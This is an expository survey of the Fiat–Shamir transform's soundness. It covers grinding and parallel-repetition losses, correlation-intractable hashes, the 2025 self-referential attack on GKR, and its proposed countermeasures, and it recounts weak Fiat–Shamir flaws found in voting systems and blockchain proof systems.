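After the transform, the prover in a protocol with several challenges can search for a good value of each challenge in turn. Suppose a protocol has 40 rounds, each challenge is a single coin flip, and a cheating prover can prepare a message for heads or for tails but not for both. The interactive error is 2^(−40). After the transform, the prover prepares a first message for heads and hashes it to get the coin flip. If the result is tails, it tries another message. Once it gets heads, it keeps that message and moves on to the second round. Each round takes two tries on average, so the prover needs only about 80 hashes in total.

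Canetti, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fiat-Shamir From Simpler Assumptions* that this happens whenever one repeats a constant-error proof sequentially, even with a random oracle. If the 40 copies instead run in parallel, a single hash of all 40 first messages gives all 40 coins, and the prover must match them all at once, which takes about 2^40 hashes.

For protocols with μ challenges, the transform can multiply the soundness error by up to about Q^μ, where Q is the number of hashes the prover computes. With four challenges and 2^50 hashes, this factor is 2^200. The bound has the same form as the one for a prover that can restart the verifier, because computing a hash privately and then changing the message is effectively a restart.

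Many useful protocols lose much less. Schnorr's protocol has the property that two accepted conversations with the same first message reveal the secret. A protocol with μ challenges is special-sound if one can compute the secret from a tree of accepted conversations, with k_i different values of the i-th challenge at each branching point. If the i-th challenge has N_i possible values, the interactive error is

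κ = 1 − (1 − (k₁ − 1)/N₁) × … × (1 − (k_μ − 1)/N_μ),

which is 1/11 for Schnorr's protocol modulo 23. After the transform, the error is at most (Q + 1) × κ, however many challenges there are. Here κ refers to knowledge: it is the highest probability with which a prover can pass without knowing the secret.

The difference depends on how many lucky challenges a cheating prover needs. In a typical special-sound protocol, the prover needs only one, so its chance of success grows in proportion to the number of hashes it computes. In the protocol with 40 coins, it needs 40. In the interactive version it must get all 40 in a single run, but with the hash it can collect them one at a time.

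Running copies of a special-sound protocol in parallel can bring the large loss back. Suppose a protocol has four challenges, and a prover can cheat if any of them falls in a set containing 1/1,024 of the possible values. One copy has an error of about 4/1,024 = 2^(−8), and 16 parallel copies have an error of about 2^(−128). After the transform, a prover can divide the copies into four groups of four. In the first round it searches for messages that give lucky challenges in all four copies of the first group, which takes about 1,024^4 = 2^40 hashes. It then does the same for the second group in the second round, and so on. The attack takes about 2^42 hashes, or 73 minutes at a billion per second. Some published protocols have this structure and are based on lattices, which are common in cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

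Canetti and colleagues introduced another condition, round-by-round soundness, that rules out such attacks. Under this condition, some partial conversations count as doomed. A conversation about a false claim starts out doomed, and a doomed conversation stays doomed after the next challenge except with a tiny probability. The verifier rejects any conversation that ends doomed.

One example is the sumcheck protocol, in which the prover claims that the values of a polynomial P(x₁, …, x_m) at all inputs of 0s and 1s add up to v. The prover sends a polynomial g(x₁), which should equal the sum of P over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, x_m. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v and draws a random field element r. The new claim is that the values of P(r, x₂, …, x_m) over the remaining 0/1 inputs add up to g(r). If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong g to pass the check. Two different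 polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, so the new claim is also false except with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. The conversation is doomed as long as the current claim is false.

With a random oracle, each query has probability at most d/|F| of turning a doomed transcript into one that is no longer doomed. If d is 3 and the field has 2^128 elements, a cheating prover that makes 2^50 queries succeeds with probability at most about 3 × 2^(−78), and the number of rounds barely affects this bound.

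*Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* applies such tools to a widely used family of short non-interactive arguments. It shows that their security after the transform is similar to what is known for the interactive versions.

### Proofs without a random oracle

A real hash function is a short public program, so the prover can study its code and nobody can change its values halfway through, as Pointcheval and Stern's method requires. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai constructed an argument that the transform makes unsound with every concrete hash function, so a proof without random oracles cannot cover all protocols.

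Most such proofs rely on a property called correlation intractability. Canetti and colleagues define it for a relation R, a set of input-output pairs (u, v). The relation is sparse if, for every input u, only a negligible fraction of the outputs v have (u, v) in R. A family of hash functions is correlation intractable for R if no polynomial-size program, given a randomly chosen function h from the family, can find an input u with (u, h(u)) in R, except with negligible probability.

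For Freivalds' check with a vector r over a field of 2^128 elements, the hash function's input is (A, B, C) and its output is r. The relation contains the pairs in which C is wrong, meaning C ≠ AB, but A(Br) = Cr. For each wrong C, at most a fraction 2^(−128) of the vectors r satisfy this equation. A cheating prover has to find a wrong C for which the hash of (A, B, C) is one of these vectors, and correlation intractability rules this out. The hash function does not have to behave like a random oracle in any other way.

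In a protocol with many rounds, the relation pairs each doomed conversation with the challenges that would make it no longer doomed. Round-by-round soundness makes this relation sparse. Any accepted proof of a false claim starts doomed and ends no longer doomed, so it must contain such a pair.

The method applies more readily to proofs than to arguments. In an argument, acceptable answers may exist for most challenges, and the prover fails only because it cannot compute them. In Schnorr's protocol, every challenge has an acceptable answer, so the relation contains every pair and is not sparse.

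The first hash functions shown to be correlation intractable for all sparse relations relied on assumptions about adversaries with partly unlimited power. Canetti and colleagues restricted the goal to relations for which a program can quickly pick a random bad output for any input. For Freivalds' check over a finite field, the program can do this by solving the linear equations (AB − C)r = 0.

One of the results listed in *Fiat-Shamir* (Canetti, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is that the transform is sound for the GKR protocol, which uses sumcheck to verify a computation layer by layer. The result holds with an explicit hash function, for a class of computations that split well into parallel steps. It assumes that no efficient attack on certain fully homomorphic encryption schemes does much better than guessing the key. These schemes let one run programs on encrypted data without decrypting it.

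A second result gives non-interactive zero-knowledge arguments for every problem in NP. One version assumes that a fully homomorphic scheme stays secure when an encryption of its own secret key is public. The construction works as follows:

1. The public description of the hash function contains an encrypted dummy program D and the encrypted key.
2. To hash an input u, one runs D on u under encryption, and then continues the computation so that the output is an encryption of the opposite of what D(u) would decrypt to.
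3. For the security proof, suppose someone replaces D with the program f that computes the bad challenge for each first message. The prover cannot notice the change, because the program is encrypted.
4. Now h(u) decrypts to the opposite of what f(u) decrypts to, so h(u) can never equal f(u), and no first message leads to its bad challenge.

If a prover could find a bad challenge with the dummy program in place, the prover's failure after the swap would show that the encrypted program had changed.

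*Noninteractive Zero Knowledge for NP from (Plain) Learning With Errors* (Peikert and Shiehian, 2019) removed the assumption about encrypting the key. Its hash function relies only on the standard hardness of learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations modulo a number when each equation contains a small random error. In one of the function's two modes, the public key is chosen so that, with overwhelming probability, no bad pairs exist. The resulting system is a proof, sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power that knows the hash function in advance. A trusted party must still generate the key.

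The description of Peikert and Shiehian's hash function grows with the size of the program f, whereas practical systems use a single hash function for everything. Their construction also works most directly when each first message has one bad challenge, and repeated protocols often have many. In one proof that a graph has a valid colouring with three colours, the prover commits to the colours of the vertices, and the verifier picks an edge and checks that its ends differ. If one of 10 edges is wrong, nine of the verifier's 10 choices miss the error. With 1,000 copies in parallel, only a fraction of about 2^(−152) of the 10^1,000 challenges are bad, but that is still 9^1,000 challenges.

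*Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes* (Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum, 2021) uses error-correcting codes to handle bad sets of this product form, again assuming that learning with errors is hard. As a result, the parallel version of the colouring proof is not zero-knowledge, because a dishonest verifier can compute its challenge with such a hash function and obtain a transcript that convinces other people and that it could not have produced alone.

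Abram, Malavolta and Roy (2026), in *Correlation Intractability for all Batched Relations*, constructed a hash function whose complexity does not depend on the relation. It covers all relations of this product form, including those for which no efficient program can compute the bad challenges. Its security depends on a newer assumption, that the decomposed short-integer solution problem is hard.

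*Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reports that as of 2026 the covered protocols are almost all proofs with suitably restricted bad challenges, including sumcheck and GKR. For arguments, the question remains largely open, and the exceptions are mostly arguments that closely resemble proofs, plus a few specific protocols such as Schnorr's. The paper also constructs hash functions secure against much weaker provers, circuits with a small fixed number of layers, under correspondingly weak assumptions.

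Mittelbach and Venturi instead limited how much the prover can search. If there are only M possible first messages, one can guess in advance which one a cheating prover will use and be right with probability 1/M. The transform then multiplies the error by at most about M, even with a simple hash function. This bound is useful only if the interactive error is below 1/M. They knew of no natural protocol that met all their conditions, so they built examples using strong cryptographic assumptions.

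Outside these cases, designers still rely on the random oracle model. Liang and colleagues rely on it for the non-interactive version of their Transformer protocol. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026), a paper on search problems that always have a solution, leaves open whether well-studied cryptographic assumptions could replace the oracle in its main theorem.

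## Constructed attacks on Fiat–Shamir

A real hash function is a short public program, so a cheating prover can copy it into the statement it is proving. Cryptographers have known since the early 2000s how to design protocols that fail in this way with every hash function. The known examples were all contrived until Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard protocol already part of commercial software.

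### Protocols designed to fail

The idea goes back to a zero-knowledge argument that Boaz Barak published in 2001. To show that a protocol is zero-knowledge, one describes a simulator, a program that produces convincing transcripts without knowing why the claim is true. If a simulator can do this for every verifier, the verifier learns nothing from the real conversation that it could not have produced alone. Barak's simulator uses the verifier's code, and the protocol contains a second way to pass that only the simulator should be able to use. In outline:

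1. The prover commits to a program. An honest prover can commit to anything.
2. The verifier replies with a random string.
3. The prover shows that either the claim is true or the committed program, run on the commitment, outputs the verifier's string. It does not reveal which.

If the verifier sends a random 128-bit string in step 2, a program fixed in step 1 predicts it with probability 2^(−128). The simulator commits to the verifier's code, so its program always predicts the string. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the string is h(commitment), where h is the public hash function. Any prover can then commit to the code of h, which predicts the string, and pass with a false claim.

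Goldwasser and Kalai adapted Barak's technique to digital signatures in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003). They constructed three-message identification schemes that are secure when a verifier picks the challenges but become insecure signature schemes when any hash function replaces the verifier.

*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) gives a toy protocol that works in much the same way. The prover names a circuit C, which is a fixed network of gates, and claims to know a secret input w, called the witness, for which C outputs y. The prover commits to w, receives a challenge ρ, and then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C(w) is either y or a 0 followed by ρ.

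With a random 128-bit challenge, the second condition helps a cheating prover only once in 2^128 attempts. After the transform, the prover can write a circuit that computes the hash and outputs a 0 followed by the result. The prover then claims that the output is a string of 1s, which is false for every w because the circuit's output always starts with 0. To compute the hash, the circuit needs a digest of its own description (a short string that identifies it), which the prover supplies as the witness. The verifier computes the same hash and always accepts.

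No honest prover needs the second condition. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) quotes Ran Canetti on such examples: "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way." Bartusek and colleagues came closer to practice in 2019 with an attack on the standard way of building short proofs from hash functions, but they still needed at least one contrived component, such as a collision-resistant hash function made for the purpose.

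### What the black-box results exclude

These counterexamples are arguments, so they leave open whether the transform is safe for every proof. Barak, Lindell and Vadhan conjectured in 2003 that a single hash function could work for all three-message public-coin proofs. In *Why “Fiat-Shamir for Proofs” Lacks a Proof* (2013), Bitansky, Dachman-Soled and colleagues explained why nobody had proved this from a standard assumption.

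Most security proofs in cryptography are black-box reductions. They show how to use any program that breaks the scheme to solve a problem that is assumed to be hard, without looking inside the program. Bitansky and colleagues describe such assumptions as games between a challenger and an attacker. In the game for factoring, for example, the challenger sends a large number and the attacker wins by finding its factors. An assumption is falsifiable if the challenger in its game runs efficiently. They proved two results:

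- No black-box reduction from any assumption of this form can show that one hash function works for all three-message public-coin proofs.
- For many particular protocols, no black-box reduction from a falsifiable assumption can show that a given hash function works. This covers protocols with short challenges that reveal nothing to an honest verifier, if the underlying problem is hard enough even for algorithms that run in subexponential time.

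The first proof starts with a hypothetical attacker that has unlimited computing power and breaks the hash function. It then describes an efficient program whose answers look the same as the attacker's to anyone who can only ask questions. If a reduction could use the attacker to factor large numbers, it could use the efficient program instead, and factoring would be easy. So if factoring is hard, no such reduction exists.

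Neither result gives an attack on any proof. Bitansky and colleagues call it "highly believable" that the transform can be made secure for all proofs and many natural arguments. Their theorems rule out one method of proving this, but not methods that rely on stronger assumptions or use the attacker's code. Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum later gave a proof of concept based on strong assumptions about obfuscation, which hides how a program works. The first theorem also does not rule out hash functions such as Peikert and Shiehian's, which are not meant to work for every proof.

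### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The 2025 attack concerns the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The protocol checks the output of an arithmetic circuit, whose gates add and multiply numbers in a finite field. The gates form layers, and the number of layers is the circuit's depth. The verifier starts with a claim about the output, uses the sumcheck protocol to turn it into a claim about the previous layer, and repeats this until it has a claim about the input.

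To ask about a whole layer at once, the verifier treats its values as points on a polynomial. Two values y₀ and y₁ define the line

ŷ(X) = (1 − X)y₀ + X·y₁,

which equals y₀ at 0 and y₁ at 1. For longer lists there are more variables, each with degree at most 1. This polynomial is called the multilinear extension of the list.

Take a circuit with inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 97. One gate multiplies the first two inputs and another multiplies the last two, so the outputs are 6 and 20 and their extension is 6 + 14X. The verifier draws the point 3, where the extension equals 48. This is also a weighted sum of the two products, −2 × 6 + 3 × 20. To check that sum, the prover sends the polynomial

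g(X) = (5X − 2)(2X + 2)(2X + 3).

The first factor equals the weights −2 and 3 at X = 0 and X = 1. The other two factors extend the gates' left inputs (2 and 4) and right inputs (3 and 5). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −12 + 60 = 48 and draws another point, say 10. Since g(10) = 48 × 22 × 23, which is 38 modulo 97, the prover must show that the left and right extensions equal 22 and 23 at the point 10. The verifier knows the inputs and can check this itself. In a deeper circuit, the two parties would combine these two claims into one about the previous layer and repeat the process there.

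Suppose the prover claims outputs of 6 and 21 instead. Their extension is 51 at the point 3, so the prover must send a wrong polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, and it can escape detection at no more than three of the 97 possible points. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* bounds the soundness error of the interactive protocol for circuits with gates of degree up to 3. For 2^20 outputs and 20 layers that each read 2^20 values, the error is at most 3,240/|F|, or about 2^(−112) in the paper's field of about 2^124 elements.

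In practice, part of the input is usually a witness that the verifier doesn't see. The prover commits to the witness's multilinear extension before the first challenge, and later proves its value at the one point where the verifier needs it. The result is an argument, because it relies on the prover being unable to change what it committed to. The verifier also keeps only a digest of the circuit, so that it does not have to read the whole circuit for every proof. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the first challenge is

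r = h(digest of C, x, y, α),

where x is the public input, y is the claimed output and α is the commitment to the witness.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

Two different outputs can have extensions that agree at one point. If the prover knows that the verifier will ask about that point, it can claim the wrong output and still face a true claim afterwards. The first attack uses a circuit C* that arranges this. It has no public input, and it takes a witness w:

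1. Read w as a circuit digest.
2. Compute the commitment α to w.
3. Compute γ = h(w, (0, 0), α).
4. Output (γ, γ − 1).

The prover claims to know a witness that makes the circuit output (0, 0), but no such witness exists because the two outputs always differ by 1.

The extension of (γ, γ − 1) is γ − X, and that of (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so they agree only at X = γ. A verifier that draws its point at random picks γ with probability 1/|F|. In the non-interactive version, the prover uses the digest of C* as the witness. The verifier then computes its challenge r by hashing the digest of C*, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment α. C* hashed the same values in step 3, so r = γ. For example, if the hash is 53 modulo 97, the circuit outputs (53, 52), whose extension is zero at 53, as the prover claimed. The remaining claim is true, and the prover follows the honest protocol to the end.

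If a prover learned its challenge and then changed the circuit to fit it, the challenge would change too. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, Matthew Green compares this to a time traveller who kills their own grandfather. The attack avoids the problem because the prover never changes anything after hashing. C* computes γ when it runs and receives its own digest as the witness, so neither value has to be written into its code.

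Khovratovich and colleagues' first theorem is that a bad circuit exists for every choice of hash function and commitment scheme. The protocol only has to allow circuits slightly deeper than one that computes the commitment and then the hash, and witnesses with room for the digest. A 256-bit digest, for example, takes two 128-bit field elements. Replacing the hash function with a stronger one doesn't help, because the prover can write a new circuit for it. The attack succeeds with certainty and needs neither unusual computing power nor the repeated hashing that grinding requires.

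The theorem is consistent with the proof that the transform is sound for GKR with certain explicit hash functions. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that this line of work has dealt mainly with deterministic computations, which have no hidden witness. Their attack involves a witness, and the prover also chooses the circuit after learning the hash function.

### An equivalent circuit for any function

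The second attack starts from almost any circuit C that a user might want, whereas a user could try to avoid the first by refusing proofs about strange circuits like C*. For any input x* and output y*, the attacker can efficiently build a new circuit that computes the same function as C, along with an accepted proof that some witness makes the new circuit output y* on x*. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that grades homework. The altered program gives every student the same grade as the original, but a student with wrong answers can produce an accepted proof that it marked them correct.

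The new circuit ends with a selector:

S(a, b, c, d) = (a − b)(c − d) + d.

The selector S(a, b, c, d) outputs c if a = b + 1 and d if a = b. The circuit computes the true output y = C(x, w), then a number γ, and finally S(γ, γ − 1, y, y*). The first two arguments always differ by 1, so the result is y for any γ. For example, if y is 30 and y* is 70, the output is 1 × (30 − 70) + 70 = 30.

The cheating prover claims that the output is y* and pretends that the selector received (0, 0, y, y*). With those values it really would output y*, which is 70 in the example. GKR works backwards from the output, so it checks the selector first, and the prover can get through this stage by following the honest protocol for the pretended values. The verifier is left with a claim about the extension of the selector's four inputs at a point (z₁, z₂). At that point, the extensions of the real and pretended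 inputs differ by

(1 − z₂)(γ − z₁)

when y is a single number. If γ = z₁, the difference is zero and the claim is also true for the real inputs.

The circuit therefore has to predict z₁, which it does by simulating both sides of the selector stage, with the hash function as the verifier and the pretended values as the selector's inputs. The pretended values do not include γ, so the circuit can finish the simulation before it sets γ to the resulting z₁. As in the first attack, it gets its own digest from the witness. The prover then completes the proof honestly, using the real values.

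C can be any circuit whose witness is at least as long as the digest. The new circuit is deeper than C because it computes the commitment and a series of hashes, one after another. The number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the output length.

The altered circuit gives the right output on every input, so testing it cannot expose the attack. Detection requires inspecting how the circuit computes its output, and an attacker could obfuscate the code to make this difficult. Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any security guarantee must depend on how a circuit is written as well as the function it computes. They do not think the attack applies to very simple circuits with one standard form, such as those that some proof systems use to multiply a long list of numbers.

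### Circuits chosen before the hash function

In the first two attacks, the prover writes its circuit for a particular hash function and commitment scheme, including any random keys they use. The third result shows that fixing the circuit before choosing the keys is not always a sufficient defence, because some general-purpose circuits are unsafe even though they contain neither the hash function nor the commitment scheme.

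One version uses a circuit that simulates a general-purpose computer. The circuit takes a program as its witness, runs it for a fixed number of steps to get a result γ, and outputs (γ, γ − 1). The prover supplies a program that computes the first challenge. That challenge depends on the commitment to the witness, and the witness is the program, so the program has to compute a function of its own code. Programs that print their own code, called quines, exist in every general-purpose language, and the same technique lets a program compute other functions of its code. The circuit must be very deep, which makes this version less practical.

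The other version is more efficient but assumes that commitments are additive. Its circuit reads a description of a smaller circuit from the witness and runs it on the rest of the witness. Additivity means that the commitment to the whole witness is the sum of the commitments to these two parts. The prover includes the commitment to the description in the smaller circuit's input. The smaller circuit computes the commitment to its own input and adds the two commitments to get the commitment to the whole witness. It can then compute the challenge without having its own description.

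Elliptic-curve schemes have this additive property, and lattice-based schemes have a weaker form of it. Khovratovich and colleagues could not mount the attack directly on FRI-based schemes, which commit to data with hashes. But many modern FRI-based protocols combine separate hashes for different polynomials into one commitment. The attack works on these protocols because the prover can pass the hash of one part to another.

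### How serious the attack is

According to Quanta Magazine, the attack grew out of a prize planned by the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. The foundation would pay for an attack on any Fiat–Shamir proof protocol that used the hash function Poseidon. It asked Ron Rothblum to review a draft of the announcement. He objected that cryptographers had known for decades how to contrive a breakable one, and was startled that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of this work. Blockchains use these proofs to check computations done by outside computers, so a false proof could make it look as if one person had paid another a million dollars.

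Before publishing, the three researchers notified the company Polyhedra, whose proof system Expander uses this type of protocol. Polyhedra issued a patch based on a mitigation the researchers had suggested.

Opinions differ on how much the attack matters outside theory. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations it covers "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and does not expect practical attacks to follow. He thinks the attack matters because it rules out general proofs of security for the transform. Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample had already ruled them out, but with a protocol that nobody would use.

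Thaler called the result "fantastic" but told Quanta Magazine that bugs in implementations were a more pressing concern. He argued that developers are unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious code, since other programs would probably be more efficient. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) later supported the concern about bugs, reporting that six proof systems, including Expander, did not always hash all the public data in a claim before generating challenges. This is an ordinary mistake, and the GKR attack works even without it.

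Canetti and Yogev take the attack more seriously. Canetti pointed out that programmers often modify code to run on different systems and that complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker could slip in the malicious part unnoticed. Yogev believes that someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

Much of this disagreement depends on who writes the circuit. If the verifier wrote it, or can read and understand all of it, a prover has no opportunity to insert the malicious part. Thaler's point about efficiency is also strong when developers compare several programs for a fixed task, but it is weaker when customers or other outsiders supply the programs, because an attacker doesn't mind if the program is slow. Schneier's description fits the first attack better than the second, in which the malicious circuit does the same useful job as the original.

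Green is particularly concerned about general-purpose and recursive proof systems. A recursive proof shows that another proof is valid, so recursion can compress many proofs into one. Its circuit must contain the inner proof's verifier, and therefore the Fiat–Shamir hash function, so a ban on circuits that contain the hash function would rule out recursion. The random oracle model cannot justify these proofs, because no small circuit can contain a truly random function.

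Khovratovich and colleagues call their finding "very concerning" and ask for more study of other protocols. They identify two features of the GKR argument that made the attack possible. First, it can prove statements about general computations, whereas Fiat and Shamir designed the transform for identification schemes, which had one specific purpose. Second, the prover commits only to the witness, not to the intermediate steps of the computation, so the circuit can compute the hash without the prover committing to the steps of that calculation. They know of no attacks on protocols without these features but do not claim that such protocols are safe.

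### Countermeasures and a second class of attacks

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest mitigating the attack by making sure the circuits cannot compute the hash function. A designer could use a hash function that needs more depth than the protocol allows, or reduce the circuit's depth by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. They say the security of these measures is an open question.

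Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical. The verifier has to compute the hash function too, so if hashing is harder than running the circuit, checking the proof takes more work than repeating the computation. The hash would also have to be hard to compute on every input that a prover might arrange, which is a much stronger requirement than being hard in general.

They propose instead to put a puzzle between the prover's first message and the challenge:

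1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes more steps than the circuit has gates.
3. It hashes the statement, the first message and the solution to get the challenge.

The prover includes the solution in its proof, and the verifier can check it quickly. A malicious circuit is too small to solve the puzzle itself. The prover cannot give the circuit the solution as part of the witness either, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to the witness. Adding the solution to the witness would change the puzzle.

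Bitcoin's puzzle, which asks for an input whose hash starts with many zeros, would not be secure enough, because a single guess can solve a puzzle that takes about ℓ steps on average with probability 1/ℓ. In Arnon and Yogev's puzzle, the prover builds a tree of hashes with ℓ/2 leaves and then has to open a random selection of them. If ℓ is 2^30 and the prover opens 128 leaves, it computes about a billion hashes, while the verifier checks 128 paths of 29 hashes, or about 3,700 hashes. A solver that computes at most ℓ/4 hashes after seeing the puzzle can have prepared at most half of the leaves, so all 128 opened leaves are in that half with probability at most 2^(−128). Even with 2^60 hashes computed beforehand, the solver succeeds with probability about 2^(−68).

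Arnon and Yogev prove their transform secure in a version of the random oracle model in which circuits can also query the oracle. The ordinary transform fails in this model, so the model captures the weakness behind the known attacks. The proof covers only three-message protocols. It does not apply to GKR, because the GKR verifier needs a short description of the circuit, and a circuit that queries a random function has none. For GKR, they offer evidence but no proof. An attack on their version would have to exploit a feature of GKR that the 2025 attack does not use. Their method also does not stop some contrived attacks, including the one by Bartusek and colleagues.

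*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to proof systems in which a program generates the statement. Many modern systems convert an ordinary program written by the user into a list of equations, in a format called R1CS, before proving anything. If the challenge depends on the program but not on the equations it generates, an attacker who controls the program can break soundness, provided the conversion can carry out rich enough computations. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. More generally, the attack works on any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare an accepted transcript before the statement is fixed.

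The remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is for statements that no program generated. The proof does not show that the underlying protocol is sound with a real hash function, which designers still assume. For example, *Sable* (November 2026), a sumcheck argument for checking the output of large language models, models its hash function as a random oracle.

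## Predictable challenges in deployed systems

The attack on GKR works even against correct implementations of the Fiat–Shamir transform. Most known failures in deployed systems have simpler causes. Either a programmer leaves a value out of the hash, so the prover can choose it after computing the challenge, or a machine that should draw random numbers produces predictable ones.

### Choosing the claim last

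*How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) uses "weak Fiat–Shamir" for a version of the transform that hashes only the prover's first message, not the statement.

Schnorr's protocol modulo 23 is enough to show how a prover can exploit this. The prover claims to know the secret exponent behind a public key y, and the reader accepts a proof (a, s) if 2^s = a·y^c. Suppose the challenge c is H(a) instead of H(y, a). A forger picks a = 12 and s = 9 arbitrarily and finds that H(12) = 4. It now needs a key y with

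y^4 = 2^9/12 = 6/12 = 12 mod 23.

Cubing undoes the fourth power here, because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. So y = 12^3 = 3, and the proof (12, 9) passes for the public key 3 because both sides of the test equal 6. The forger never used the exponent behind that key, and could not find it in a large group. If the hash had included y, switching to the key 3 would have changed the challenge. For example, if H(3, 12) were 7, the right side would be 1 and the reader would reject the proof.

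The omission is harmless if someone else fixes the key beforehand, as with ordinary Schnorr signatures.

### Elections

Helios is an online voting system. The Université catholique de Louvain used it to elect its president, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used it to elect its board. A group of trustees creates the election key. Each voter encrypts a 0 or a 1 for each candidate and proves that the encrypted number is one of those two. Helios adds up the encrypted votes, and the trustees decrypt the total and prove that they did so correctly. Helios computed the challenges in these proofs by hashing only the provers' first messages, but the challenges should also have depended on the key and the encrypted votes.

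Bernhard and colleagues showed that dishonest trustees could compute a challenge first and then choose an election key and a ballot to fit it. The ballot could add or subtract any number of votes for a candidate and still carry a valid proof that it contained a 0 or a 1. Nobody could tell this proof from an honest one. The attack works for only one encrypted vote per election, because the election key has to fit that challenge.

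A trustee could also "prove" a wrong decryption, which would turn the result into a random number without revealing who was responsible. If the trustees had also learned the random numbers voters used to encrypt their votes, and controlled the last voter, they could have announced any result they liked.

Bernhard and colleagues tried the attacks on the live Helios site, and they succeeded. Every past election they knew of had produced a tally, so nobody had used the attack that destroys the result in those elections. In the Louvain election and the IACR's 2010 election, the rules limited how many candidates a voter could choose, and the possible manipulation was too small to change the outcome. The extra-votes attack was harder to rule out in elections without such a limit, such as the IACR's in 2011. They suggested that trustees could check for it by shuffling the ballots and decrypting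 them one by one. The repair only required adding a few more values to the hash.

The same mistake appeared in sVote, the voting system that Scytl built for Swiss Post. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, by Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov, lists it alongside Helios. *How Not to Prove Your Election Outcome* (2020), by Thomas Haines, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, describes the flaws. The hash in the proof of correct decryption left out part of the statement, so an authority could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. After the researchers reported the flaws in 2019, Swiss Post withheld the system from that May's vote. The Swiss government said it had no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

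### Hidden payments

Several blockchains hide the amounts people pay each other, so the network relies on a proof that nobody has created money. Someone who forges this proof can create as much money as they want.

Incognito Chain, for example, checks that the hidden amounts going into a payment equal those coming out, but it adds them modulo a very large number. If that number were 97, a payer could turn a coin worth 10 into coins worth 60 and 47, because 107 leaves a remainder of 10. To prevent this, the payer also has to prove that every amount is below a limit, using a system called Bulletproofs. The challenge in this proof should have depended on the commitments to those amounts. Incognito left them out of the challenge computation, so an attacker could compute the challenge first and then choose amounts above the limit.

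The mistake came from the original Bulletproofs paper. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed a series of such flaws, called "Frozen Heart", in 2022, and the paper was corrected that year. According to Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023), the error had stood for more than four years. Incognito had been running since 2019. Researchers reported its flaw in April 2023, and it released a fix within a week. An attacker could have stolen millions of dollars, possibly without anyone ever noticing, because the system hides amounts and identities.

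### How many implementations had the flaw

The Incognito flaw turned up in the broadest survey of this kind of error. Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) examined open-source implementations of modern proof systems and found 36 with weak Fiat–Shamir, affecting 12 systems. In a later talk on the work, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) said they had examined more than 75 implementations, so a little under half had the flaw.

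That is not the share of deployed systems that an attacker could have robbed, because open-source code may have no users and the attack needs a public value that the forger doesn't have to choose. In Plonk, another widely used proof system, the forger has to solve one linear equation in the public values, so it can choose all of them except one, which comes out looking random. Whether this hinders the forger depends on the application. Nguyen and colleagues point out that payment systems often have a suitable value, because each payment carries a random-looking number that stops people from spending the same coin twice.

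Dusk Network's version of Plonk left the public values out of the hash that produced the verifier's challenges, so an attacker could have created a coin worth a trillion DUSK, the network's currency. Dao and colleagues reported this in March 2022, four days before Dusk launched a test network, and Dusk deployed a patch in April. No users' money was at risk, but the researchers could not say whether anyone had carried out the attack, because forged proofs look the same as honest ones.

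Other programs hashed the claim but made different mistakes. From May 2021 until May 2023, the toolkit SnarkJS computed some of its Plonk challenges from only the prover's latest message. A forger could therefore choose its messages in reverse order, starting with the one that determined the final test point. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no losses when they wrote about the flaw, though nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used SnarkJS at the time.

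Some libraries that let several parties share a signing key, so that none of them can sign alone, hashed everything but joined the pieces ambiguously. If a program puts a dash between items, the lists ["a-a", "a"] and ["a", "a-a"] both become "a-a-a" and produce the same challenge. A forger could compute the challenge and then rearrange its messages to suit it. This flaw allowed one dishonest party to recover the whole key from a single signature. As of mid-2023, it affected libraries from Binance, Taurus and Thorchain, among others.

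### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Such flaws continued to appear after warnings about them became better known. In 2025, Solana, a large blockchain, had to fix two in the program that checks its confidential transfers. On 16 April a researcher reported that the program, which auditors had already reviewed, left some components of a proof out of the hash. According to the Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem*, an attacker could have created unlimited tokens or withdrawn them from any account that used the feature. While distributing the patch, engineers found a similar flaw elsewhere in the code and wrote a second patch.

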